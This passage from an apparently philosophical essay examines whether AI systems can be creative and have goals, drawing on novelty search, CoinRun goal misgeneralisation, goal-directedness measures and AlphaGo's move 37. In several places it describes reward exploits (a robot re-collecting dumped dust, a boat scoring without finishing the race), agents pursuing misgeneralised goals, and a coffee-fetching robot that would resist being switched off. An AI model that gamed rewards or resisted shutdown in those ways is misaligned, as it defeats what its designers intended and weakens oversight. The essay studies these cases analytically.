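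The comparison also depends on the choice of objective. Straight-line distance is a poor guide in a maze full of dead ends. Search by objective would probably have done much better with a score for distance along the corridors, which would have led the robots towards the exit at every step. Lehman and Stanley could reply that writing such a score requires already knowing the way through the maze, and that nobody knows the way for ambitious problems. This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower claim than their paper's title might suggest, which is that pursuing an objective directly can fail when people cannot tell what progress towards it looks like.

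The robots that escaped served an end in the sense that people retained them because they wanted a robot that could get through the maze. The search that produced them favoured novelty and took no account of the exit. But the program also checked whether each robot had reached the exit, and stopped when one had. Without that check, Lehman and Stanley note, the search could have continued long afterwards, producing robots that stopped in slightly different places.

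### Recent systems that search for discoveries

Researchers still disagree about how far AI systems can get beyond what they have learned. The 2026 essay *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* argues that AI lacks creative power. It cites *Neuroevolution*, a 2025 textbook by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, for the claim that neural networks "interpolate well within the space of their training" but extrapolate poorly outside it. Even if that is true of a network working alone, a program that uses the network in a search, testing many variations and building on the ones that work, may reach results that the network would hardly ever have produced in one attempt.

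In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and high-scoring versions become starting points for further changes. People write the test, so they set the goal. The variations are only partly blind, because a model trained on large amounts of code proposes far fewer hopeless changes than random variation would. But it cannot predict which changes will succeed, so the test is still needed.

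The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its developers score each version on programming problems, so it has an objective, but it also keeps an archive in which versions with mediocre scores can still become parents. In their experiments, building only on the latest version produced much smaller gains. A version that scores poorly may contain a change that a later one depends on. Novelty search keeps a robot that has wandered away from the exit for the same reason.

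## Creativity that is neither accidental nor intended

When AlphaEvolve finds a faster program, users can check its speed by running and timing it, without needing to know whether anything intended it. Product-first accounts treat creativity similarly, as something judges can find in an output without asking how it came about.

### Judging the output alone

Amabile thinks judges shouldn't need to know where a product came from. She tells them to ask instead whether it is new compared with other products in its domain and whether it is "appropriate for some task or problem". In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, the first version of *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) use this approach to argue that a system is creative if it produces things that are new and valuable, and that many AI systems are creative because they do this.

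The spilled paint is a problem for the first step, because the visitor who tripped also produced something new and valuable, so by this argument he was creative too. Amabile could avoid that result by limiting her account to products, but then it would cover only an AI system's pictures, and we would need another way to decide whether the system itself is creative.

The main reason to ignore the process anyway is that knowing about it seems to bias people. Pearson and colleagues cite several studies in which people valued a work less, and were less likely to call it creative, when they believed that AI had made it. In some of these studies, people preferred the AI's work when it was unlabelled or falsely labelled. Other research suggests that people treat effort as a sign of creativity, which counts against anything a machine produces in seconds. The argument is that philosophers reinforce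 these habits when they insist that creativity requires intention, and that people then overlook things they could have used.

This is convincing for a piece of code, which works equally well whoever wrote it. But it depends on the blind rating being correct and any departure from it being a distortion, which a defender of the intention condition would dispute. Someone who learns that a chatbot wrote a moving letter may feel that she has found out something about the letter. Pearson and colleagues accept this for love letters and eulogies, which have to be sincere to be any good, and would keep the intention requirement there. They would also keep it for psychologists who study human creativity and for lawyers who need to know who was responsible for a fraud. But they would drop it from the general definition, so that people could call a cure for cancer creative even if a language model found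 it.

### Doing something creative and being creative

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish two kinds of creativity. Functionalist creativity depends on what an observer can find in the output, which has to be new, valuable and to some degree surprising. Ontological creativity depends on the process, the maker and the maker's surroundings. They conclude that current AI agents have functionalist creativity, though not in its highest form, and lack important parts of ontological creativity.

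An AI agent, in the sense used here, is a program that runs a language model in a loop. A language model is a system trained to predict how a text continues. At each step, the model receives the task, a summary of what has happened so far and the latest result, then writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the next input. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another action.

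Such an agent can be creative in a single step, in the final product, or in both. A chef may invent a new way to cut carrots without changing the stew, and a series of ordinary steps can lead to an original result.

Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that AI agents can carry out two of Boden's three processes, combining ideas and exploring what existing rules permit. They mention a new formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, proposed after finding a pattern in expressions it had simplified. They deny that agents can carry out the third process, changing the rules themselves, because a model of human language draws on what people have already thought. They infer this from how the models work. No experiment has tested it, and they concede that a systematic test may be impossible. The inference also seems too quick, because a language model can give some probability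 to a sentence that nobody has ever written, and Franceschelli and Musolesi allow that further training might push a model away from the human patterns it first learned.

On the ontological side they find some progress. An agent that drafts an answer, checks it and tries again is following roughly the process that Amabile described in people. Three things are still missing:

- **Motivation.** The agent works on tasks that others set, without any interest of its own in them.
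- **Lasting experience.** What happens during one task normally leaves no trace in the language model, which approaches the next task unchanged.
- **Intention and personality.** The agent follows a programmed routine, and its answer does not express a character or a purpose.

Franceschelli and Musolesi connect all three with a lack of consciousness. They conclude that intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but that a system would also have to be sentient to *be* creative, at least on the stricter philosophical definitions.

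Creativity probably doesn't require the first two. A copywriter who only wants to go home at five can still write an original jingle. A pianist with amnesia so severe that she will remember nothing of the evening tomorrow might still improvise something new and beautiful. That leaves intention, where the division mostly restates the old disagreement, since opponents of the intention condition would deny that being creative requires it.

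The division also fails to separate pictures that came about in very different ways, which matters for the paint case. Functionalist creativity, as described, covers both a lucky spill and a picture from a carefully trained system, and neither has the ontological kind.

### The tuned guitar

Guitarists sometimes use an open tuning, in which strumming the strings without pressing any of them plays a chord. A child who has never held a guitar can therefore play a chord just by strumming. She didn't intend the chord, but it wasn't luck either, because somebody had tuned the strings so that any strum would produce one. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, uses this example to argue that a result can be unintended without being an accident.

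He thinks training a neural network is roughly like tuning a guitar by turning its pegs. A network that learns to recognise pictures of goats starts with random connection strengths, so its first answers are useless. After each trial, the training algorithm adjusts the connections a little, depending on whether the answer was right. After thousands or millions of trials, the network can recognise goats in pictures that were not in the training set. Networks that produce pictures learn by similar adjustments. Training makes them likely to produce good pictures, whether or not anything in the network intends a particular one.

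Langland-Hassan also uses the goat network to answer people who say that the programmer is the creative one. Nobody wrote a rule for recognising goats, and perhaps nobody could. He contrasts this with older programs that followed explicit instructions, whose writers, he thinks, must already have had the interesting results in mind. That isn't always true, since people can write down the rules of long multiplication without having thought of every product, and the designers of novelty search did not know what routes their robots would take. But his point about trained networks doesn't depend on the contrast.

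Langland-Hassan's human example is the songwriter Neil Young, who says he sits down and plays, stops when he notices himself trying to think, and starts again when an idea comes "out of nowhere". Langland-Hassan holds that Young's genes and past experiences have tuned him so finely that good songs can come from him without his intending them. Paul Simon similarly says he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say.

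These examples show that a songwriter can have a goal without intending particular lines. Young sits down to write songs, and he stops on purpose when thinking gets in the way. Simon consciously tries not to think in order to get better lyrics. Both are quite like the child who set out to make up a joke about baseball without a particular joke in mind.

The network is a better example because even a general intention is much harder to find in it. Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to write a twelve-line poem about whether AI is creative, and then to explain its choices. GPT-4 described a plan in which alternate lines rhymed, but the poem was in rhyming couplets, so the description was poor evidence that it had followed a plan. Langland-Hassan points out that human artists are often just as unable to explain where their best ideas came from.

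He suggests that we could attribute a modest goal to AI systems, that of carrying out the wishes of the people who prompt them, and so compare them to artists who work for a patron. But he leaves this undecided because he doubts that creativity requires agency at all.

### Flukes and repetition

*Creativity Reconsidered* makes two objections to the tuning account. One is that a single good output from a tuned system could still be a fluke. Suppose the open-tuned guitar falls down the stairs and its strings happen to catch on the banisters in a rhythm that makes a wonderful riff. The tuning explains why the notes go together, but not the rhythm, which was as lucky as the spilled paint.

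The other objection is that a tuned system may only repeat itself. The guitar reliably gives the same chord on every strum, so nothing it plays after the first strum is new.

Langland-Hassan can answer the objection about repetition fairly easily. He counts a system as creative only if its products are new to it, surprising and valuable, and he never says that the guitar is creative. He uses it, successfully, to show that there is something between an accident and an intention.

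The objection about flukes is harder to answer, because tuning can explain some features of a result and leave others to chance. Training may make it nearly certain that a language model's verses rhyme but do very little to make them witty. If one verse is very funny, the joke may then be an accident even though the rhyme is not. We could check by running the model again on similar requests. It would be strange to call the first verse a fluke if half of the new ones were as funny, but luck would be the better explanation if we had to read ten thousand before finding another.

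### Creativity as an ability

That test applies to the model rather than a single verse, and Pearson and colleagues make the same shift in their own proposal. *Creativity Reconsidered* treats creativity as an ability, a stable capacity to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. The paper's first version instead proposed a consistency requirement, under which a thing is creative if it is new, valuable and "the product of a system that can *consistently* generate novel and valuable objects". Both proposals exclude the visitor in the studio, because we have no reason to expect a good picture the next time he trips. Both admit AI systems that regularly produce good new work, whether or not they have conscious intentions.

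The case for consistency starts from the purpose of the word "creative", which Pearson and colleagues think is mainly to pick out sources of new and valuable things that are worth supporting. A stipend for a painter who once knocked over some paints would probably be wasted. Pythagoras is supposed to have sacrificed an ox to the muses whenever he made a discovery, which was also a waste because the sacrifice did nothing to bring about the next one. Spending money on AI systems, however, encourages their developers to build better ones.

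This is a sensible argument about where to put money, but it is less clearly an argument about creativity, since people also invest in things that aren't creative, such as oil wells. The subscription also influences the AI system's developers, not the system itself.

Consistency alone would also count too many lucky results as creative. Suppose a program makes pictures by colouring every dot at random, and one picture in a million is good. If it makes ten million a day, about ten will be good, and somebody who sorts through them can expect about ten more the next day. Pearson and colleagues explain that frequency alone does not make a source consistent, and that people also need good reasons, in the circumstances, to expect more work that is about as new and as valuable. People have excellent reasons to expect that here, yet each good picture is as much of a fluke as the spill, and the program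 is no better at making pictures than a thousand clumsy visitors would be. The later proposal can exclude the program because it produces its good pictures at random.

Treating creativity as an ability also helps with writers who produced a single great work. Emily Brontë published one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, and died about a year later. According to the first version of the paper, which cites the expression "one-hit wonder", people who do not produce creative work consistently often don't count as truly creative. That would be harsh on Brontë. But somebody can have an ability and use it only once, and the first version leaves room for this by accepting a source that is only potentially consistent. The novel is also strong evidence that she had the ability. It contains thousands of choices, any of which could have gone badly, so luck can't explain its quality the way it can explain a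 single spill that turned out well.

People usually don't need to infer so much from one work by an AI system, because they can run the system again. Langland-Hassan describes a 2023 study by Erik Guzik and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 the verbal part of the Torrance tests, a widely used set of creativity tests with tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object. They ran eight sessions and compared the results with those of 24 undergraduates. GPT-4's best session equalled or beat the best student on all three measures: the number, variety and originality of ideas.

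The average and spread of the scores from the eight sessions would be better evidence of an ability than the best score, which luck influences most. Langland-Hassan does mention that the scores varied between sessions. Still, eight good sessions would be much better evidence than one good poem. Changing the task in ways that the system's training had not prepared it for would be better still, because a system that had only learned a few successful answers would then start to repeat itself. Such a change would test both the first and second objections to tuning.

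### The wind chime

*Creativity Reconsidered* drops the requirement of conscious intention but still requires production to be "goal-directed (i.e., non-random)", so its break with the teleological account is smaller than it may seem. Livingston would object, because he thinks creative action must be intentional. But someone who holds only that new things must come from pursuing an end could agree with much of the ability account, provided that an unconscious system can pursue an end.

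The words in brackets are a problem, because a process can be non-random without being goal-directed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions snowflakes, sunsets and desert dunes as new and beautiful things that no agent made. A snow cloud reliably produces enormous numbers of intricate six-sided crystals because of how water molecules fit together when they freeze. But the process isn't directed at any outcome. If the air below is warm, the snow melts into rain, and nothing in the cloud changes to prevent it.

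A wind chime is more like Langland-Hassan's guitar. Each gust plays a tune that the chime has probably never played before, and nearly all of the tunes are pleasant because the pipes are tuned to sound good in any order. The order of the notes is random, but language models usually choose their words partly at random too, so randomness alone can't rule out creativity. It matters more that the tunes aren't good by chance. Yet the chime doesn't respond to any goal. If a pipe falls off, it keeps playing with a gap in the scale. Like an alarm clock, it has a purpose only because somebody made it for one.

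If Amabile's judges heard a recording of the chime without knowing what it was, they might well call one of its tunes creative. Her account would still involve a goal, since it requires a product to be appropriate to some task, but the task can belong to the judges or to whoever wanted the music and doesn't have to be the chime's own.

Franceschelli and Musolesi go further and say that nature is "in a sense, functionally creative", because it makes shells, leaves and landscapes that people find new, valuable and surprising, although no agent makes them. Functionalist creativity therefore doesn't require the source to have goals, so the chime can have it. Franceschelli and Musolesi can accept this because they also recognise a second, stricter kind of creativity.

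Langland-Hassan's account is less definite about whether the chime is creative. The chime's tunes are new, and tuning explains why they are pleasant, so nothing he says about tuning excludes them. He could exclude them as not surprising or valuable enough, but then a better chime might qualify. He also suggests that what AI still lacks may be an individual perspective or character to express, and a chime certainly lacks that. Neither reason for excluding the chime involves goals. His account doesn't require a goal, but he was arguing against requiring intention and doesn't discuss whether a source with no goal of any kind could be creative.

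On the ability account, the answer depends on what "goal-directed" means. If it means only that the good results are not due to chance, the chime and the snow cloud each have a small creative ability, and evolution easily counts as creative, as Pearson and colleagues want. If it means that the system tends towards some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way, neither the chime nor the cloud has a creative ability, and evolution becomes a doubtful case.

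The second reading seems better. Someone who enjoyed the tunes would sooner credit the person who tuned the pipes than the chime, and with good reason, because the chime cannot respond to a complaint. If someone asks an image generator for a picture of a lighthouse and then says that it looks too cheerful, the generator can return a darker one. A chime that sounds too cheerful will stay that way until somebody changes the pipes. This ability to adjust the work to what the task requires distinguishes the generator from the chime better than chance or consciousness does, since the chime's tunes are not flukes and neither device need be conscious. But perhaps only the user, not the generator, wants the picture to be darker.

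## What it takes for an AI system to have a goal

When an image generator darkens its picture of a lighthouse at a user's request, it is the user who wants a darker picture. Whether the generator also has a goal depends on what we count as its goal, which could be what the designers wanted, what the reward function scores, or what the trained policy itself tends to bring about.

Suppose a company wants a robot to clean floors, and rewards it during training for every gram of dust it collects. If the robot emptied its bag on the carpet and collected the same dust again, that would be a reward exploit, because it would score well without doing what the designers wanted. Suppose instead that the kitchen was the dustiest room in every training house, and the robot learned to head for the kitchen. In a house where all the dust is in the hall, it would drive past the dust to a clean kitchen, which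 would neither achieve the designers' aim nor earn any reward.

Only the policy's own tendency could make the robot itself goal-directed. The designers' aims are not enough, since an alarm clock's designers had aims too, and the reward function is just a formula that the finished robot may never use again.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence that a policy can tend towards something other than its reward comes from a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI system on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. They then moved the coin to random places. The system still dodged the enemies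 and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward function correctly rewarded getting the coin, which was what the designers wanted. But in training, running right had always led to the coin, so pursuing either goal earned the same reward. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the system go for coins anywhere.

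It is harder to say exactly what the original system was pursuing, because "run right" and "reach the wall" fit its behaviour equally well. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The system reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward, which helps to train the policy, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts therefore favoured different outcomes, but the policy chooses the actions, so "run right" is the better description of what the system did.

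In another of their games, the system earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they changed the game to have twice as many keys as chests, the system still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys rather like an end in itself.

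### A language model and a useless key

A language model usually receives its task in words, so its goal might also be what the user asks for. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its moves off the best route were towards the key.

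They also built grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, more than expected if it had no preference between the routes. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grids without a key, but with about a hundred runs of each, chance could easily explain the gap.

This pull is much weaker than the one in the chest game, and "distraction" seems a better word for it than "goal". In most runs without a door, the model left the useless key alone. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that keys were worth having.

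Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover roughly where the model and the goal were on the grid, and the model's moves broadly fitted this rough map. A wind chime has no such internal map. But a system can have information about a place without having the goal of getting there, just as a driver's map includes many places she isn't going.

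### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict what it will do, whether or not we can find them inside it. He called this way of making predictions the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its calculations, but she can predict that it will save its queen by supposing that it wants to win. As Pearson and colleagues point out, Dennett thinks that we treat other people in the same way, without direct knowledge of their mental states. On this view, a system would not have to be conscious to have goals.

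The usual objection is that this account attributes goals to too many things. We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and a stone by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. Some philosophers partly accept this consequence. Tugby says in *Teleology* that thermostats and house plants are arguably goal-directed, and that the water cycle might be too, though he does not think every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent.

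Dennett's defenders can reply that we should attribute a desire to something only if doing so improves our predictions. Supposing that a stone wants to stay put doesn't help, because we already know that stones stay put. But if we didn't suppose that a chess program wants to win, we would have almost no idea what it would do next.

This reply does not answer a more technical version of the objection. Whatever a system does, we can invent a score that its behaviour maximises. For example, a wind chime gets the highest possible score if we give it one point for each note it actually plays and none for any other.

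### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's idea to calculate how goal-directed a system is. Its first example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

1. Choose a possible goal and give it values, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
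2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence, from choosing at random to never making a mistake. At each level, assume that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Pick the level that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the one that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
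5. Subtract the same figure for a prediction that gives each direction an even chance, which is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

The mouse in this example scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions, and one that chose at random would score 0. The measure doesn't distinguish between seeking cheese and avoiding it, so a mouse that always fled from cheese would also score 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make that score negative.

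They describe the measure intuitively as a judgement of how likely it is that a good result was an accident. This explains why, in a simulated grid, the best policy for reaching a target area scored lower as they enlarged the area from one square to as many as four. A larger area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming. In the same way, we learn less about a darts player from a hit on a barn door than from a bullseye.

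To avoid the problem of the invented score, they measure goal-directedness towards outcomes in the world, not towards the system's own actions. They warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative, since almost any text would count as goal-directed. But someone still has to choose which outcomes to measure, and a strongly goal-directed system can get a low rating if nobody thinks to include the one it pursues.

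*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this measure among others and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems right when no outcome is specified, but too strong for a particular outcome, because once we ask about the cheese, it is a fact that the mouse goes towards it four times in five.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

The measure also cannot distinguish a goal from a side effect that always accompanies it, and this limitation matters more for creativity. Suppose a robot can either stay where it is or cross a strip of wet paint to reach a target. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the target and 0 for leaving tracks in the paint or staying put, and it always crosses. Because the tracks appear whenever it reaches the target, "it wants to make tracks" predicts its behaviour as well as "it wants to reach the target", and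 both goals score 0.69. If the tracks made a beautiful pattern, we could not use this measure to determine whether the robot was trying to make one.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have had no reason to start the fire if the insurers were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have had a reason if the car was going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, even though he knew that the fire would.

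The full definition compares the policy that the agent follows, π, with an alternative that it could have followed, π̂. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and if no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this. E[U] is the total value that the agent expects. (The definition also allows the agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.) An outcome that the agent values only in combination with others still counts as intended if it belongs to such a smallest set.

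For the robot, π is crossing and π̂ is staying put. The table gives the value of staying put when we guarantee different outcomes. It also covers a second robot, for which the tracks are worth 3.

| Guaranteed if the robot stays put | Value of staying put, tracks worth 0 | Value of staying put, tracks worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The target | 10 | 10 |
| The tracks | 0 | 3 |
| The target and the tracks | 10 | 13 |

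Crossing is worth 10 to the first robot. If we guarantee the target, staying put is also worth 10, so the robot intends to reach the target. If we guarantee only the tracks, staying put is worth 0, which is less than crossing. Guaranteeing both also makes staying put worth 10, but the target is enough by itself, so the tracks count as a side effect under the definition.

Crossing is worth 13 to the second robot, and staying put would be worth as much only if reaching the target and making the tracks were both guaranteed. The second robot therefore intends both outcomes, even though it behaves exactly as the first robot does.

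Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to something it values. The first robot intends to cross the strip as a means of reaching the target, but it does not intend to leave tracks, because they lead to nothing it values. In another of their examples, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it gets the coffee.

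The definition also depends on what the agent believes. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis got what he wanted, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he had no idea that running over the pedestrian would kill his uncle. The same reasoning applies to the painter who trips and spills her paints into exactly the picture she had planned.

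A lucky success can still be intended. Ward and colleagues require only that the agent could foresee the outcome, however unlikely it was. The gardener who drew walnut shells from her slips of paper would not have used them if her lettuces had been safe anyway. By this definition, she intended to protect the lettuces, even though she succeeded by luck.

### Testing for intention from the outside

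In the robot example, we are told how much the robot values each outcome. For a trained system we usually don't know this, and we can't infer it from the reward function alone. If we did, we would conclude that the CoinRun system intended to get the coin, even though the system went straight past it.

Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the definition that requires only observation. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the original CoinRun system, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not the reason it ran there. A system trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end when a coin was put in front of it, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

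The wind chime fails this test because a recording of a pleasant tune would not stop it from ringing. A thermostat passes because it switches off the boiler if the sun has already warmed the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems. They say the test is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent, and they prove that their two definitions agree for a system that always responds to changes in the best possible way, given a further condition on how it breaks ties.

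They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he also wrote that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised him to take the aspirin. By their test, GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

Another trial shows how this can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. It is more likely to have refused because the added sentence named the explosive, which it had not previously connected with the instructions, than because it had originally intended to teach him, which is what the refusal implies at face value. It is hard to tell a language model that one outcome is guaranteed without also giving it other information, because the guarantee is itself part of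 the prompt.

### How fully language models pursue a given goal

A system can have a goal and still use only part of its ability to pursue it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing how well a model did on a task with how well it could have done:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its ability − random result).

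In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model could reach 18 by measuring as carefully as it can, and it actually reaches 17. Its score is then 2/3. To estimate the height each model could reach, Everitt and colleagues tested how accurately it could measure a single block when it had nothing else to do. A model that is bad at measuring can therefore still get full marks if it measures as carefully as it can.

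Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full marks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but went ahead without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

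Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would do. The scores also measure only how strongly a model was directed at the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would make them less likely to take fifty measurements. A model could therefore have scored low because it was weakly directed at the user's goal, or because it was quite strongly directed at being brief.

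### Whose goal it is

Even a system that passed all of these tests might not have a goal of its own. In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) accepts that generative AI produces genuinely new things, and that work that follows rules can be creative, since some traditional art follows rules too. But she argues that rule-bound work is creative only when it involves agency. In her view, the rules of a generative AI system model certain functions of agency, but no such rules could give the system agency.

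A computer that simulates a storm produces no rain, but one that models the steps of long division really does divide. Whether a program that models having a goal actually has one depends on what a goal is. If a goal is an outcome that behaviour tends to reach despite obstacles, a program that models such behaviour well enough has a goal. If a goal has to matter to the system, the program could behave in this way and still have none. Thomson-Jones's claim is much more plausible on the second view, and we cannot use any of the measures above to determine which view is right.

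Others hold that an AI system's goals come from people. The intentions behind an AI picture, for example, would be those of the people who wrote the program, chose the training data and typed the prompt. Pearson and colleagues attribute versions of this view to Raphaël Millière and Elena Popa, and object that none of these people could foresee the picture. This objection is not strong, because the people involved in making the picture could still have intended one of that general kind, just as the child set out to make up a joke about baseball.

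The CoinRun agent is a better objection to the borrowing view. Nobody wanted it to run past coins, and it got no reward for doing so, so it can hardly have borrowed that goal from anyone. The agent also steered around obstacles to keep running right. This counts against the reply that running right was only a fault, like a clock running fast, because a fast clock does nothing to stay fast.

The borrowing view is more convincing for GPT-OSS-20B, which headed for the goal square because its prompt included that instruction. But people also get many of their goals from others. A courier's goal is to deliver a parcel to a particular address, even though someone else chose the address. She does have some reason of her own for accepting the job, which the model perhaps lacks.

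Many people would say that AI systems lack consciousness, which the Intentional Agency Condition requires. According to Pearson and colleagues, McClelland points out in *Does artificial creativity require artificial consciousness?* (2026) that defenders of AI creativity can easily say that an agent need not be conscious, and their opponents can just as easily say that it must be. He calls the result a "dialectical stalemate".

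Better measurements would not settle whether having a goal requires consciousness. A conscious mouse and an unconscious one that both went towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time would both score 0.19 for goal-directedness. Ordinary examples do not help much either. A commuter who takes a detour while thinking about an argument is pursuing a goal he is not conscious of at that moment, which seems to favour the defenders of AI creativity. But he could bring his destination to mind if somebody asked where he was going, and their opponents can say that this is why it counts as his goal.

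## How the accounts classify unexpected strategies and reward exploits

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move so unusual that many players thought it was a mistake, and it went on to win the game. Later that year OpenAI described a program that had learned to outscore human players in a boat-racing game without ever finishing the race. Both systems had learned by trial and error, and both surprised the people who built them. Most people admire AlphaGo's move but find the boat's strategy funny. Whether either was creative depends on the account of creativity used, and often on whose goal that account considers.

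### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was at the match with DeepMind's team. Players learn from an early age to make a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some people thought the operator placing AlphaGo's stones had made an error. In DeepMind's London office, Marc Lanctot, who had helped build the program, was watching with colleagues, one of whom was explaining the game. The commentator stopped, then tried to work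 out what the move was for, and the group spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go. According to Silver, the stone became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game.

AlphaGo chose its moves by combining a search with two kinds of neural network, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2016. A policy network gave each possible move a probability. It had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and DeepMind improved a copy of it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A value network, trained on positions from games of this kind, estimated the chance of winning from any position. During a game, the program repeated these steps many thousands of times for each move:

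1. It followed a line of play from the current position. At each step it took the move with the highest total of two numbers, the average result found for that move so far and a bonus. The bonus was proportional to P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the move's probability according to the policy network, N is how often the search had reached that position, and n is how often it had tried that move there.
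2. When the line reached a new position, the program estimated who was winning, partly with the value network and partly by playing the rest of the game out quickly.
3. It added this estimate to the averages for every move on the line.

At the end, it played the move that it had tried most often.

The bonus explains how the program could find a move that people rarely make. The journalist Cade Metz reported in *Wired* that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand. Suppose that the search has reached a position 10,000 times, and that on 3,000 of those visits it tried a popular move with a probability of 0.3. That move's bonus is 0.3 × 100 / 3,001, or about 0.01. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.0001 × 100 / 1, which is also 0.01. The search therefore eventually tries the unpopular move, and returns to it more often if the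 results are good. Unlike the gardener who drew walnut shells from her slips of paper, AlphaGo had evidence in favour of the move before playing it.

AlphaGo started by learning from human games, so the music producer Rick Rubin, whom Langland-Hassan quotes, is wrong to think that it found the move because it had learned Go from scratch. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, did learn from scratch, by playing only against itself. Silver recalls that over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people have refined over centuries. It then dropped some of them for sequences that no human player knew. In Boden's terms, the joseki had only personal novelty for AlphaGo Zero, while the replacements also had historical novelty.

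Human players now study the new sequences. Langland-Hassan, like Dharna and colleagues, cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that people's play improved after programs like AlphaGo appeared. Silver calls move 37 a clear instance of creativity and points out that it was a new idea that people now use. He also mentions the process, in which a system keeps trying new strategies and builds on the ones that work, so that millions of "micro discoveries" add up.

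### The boat that never finished

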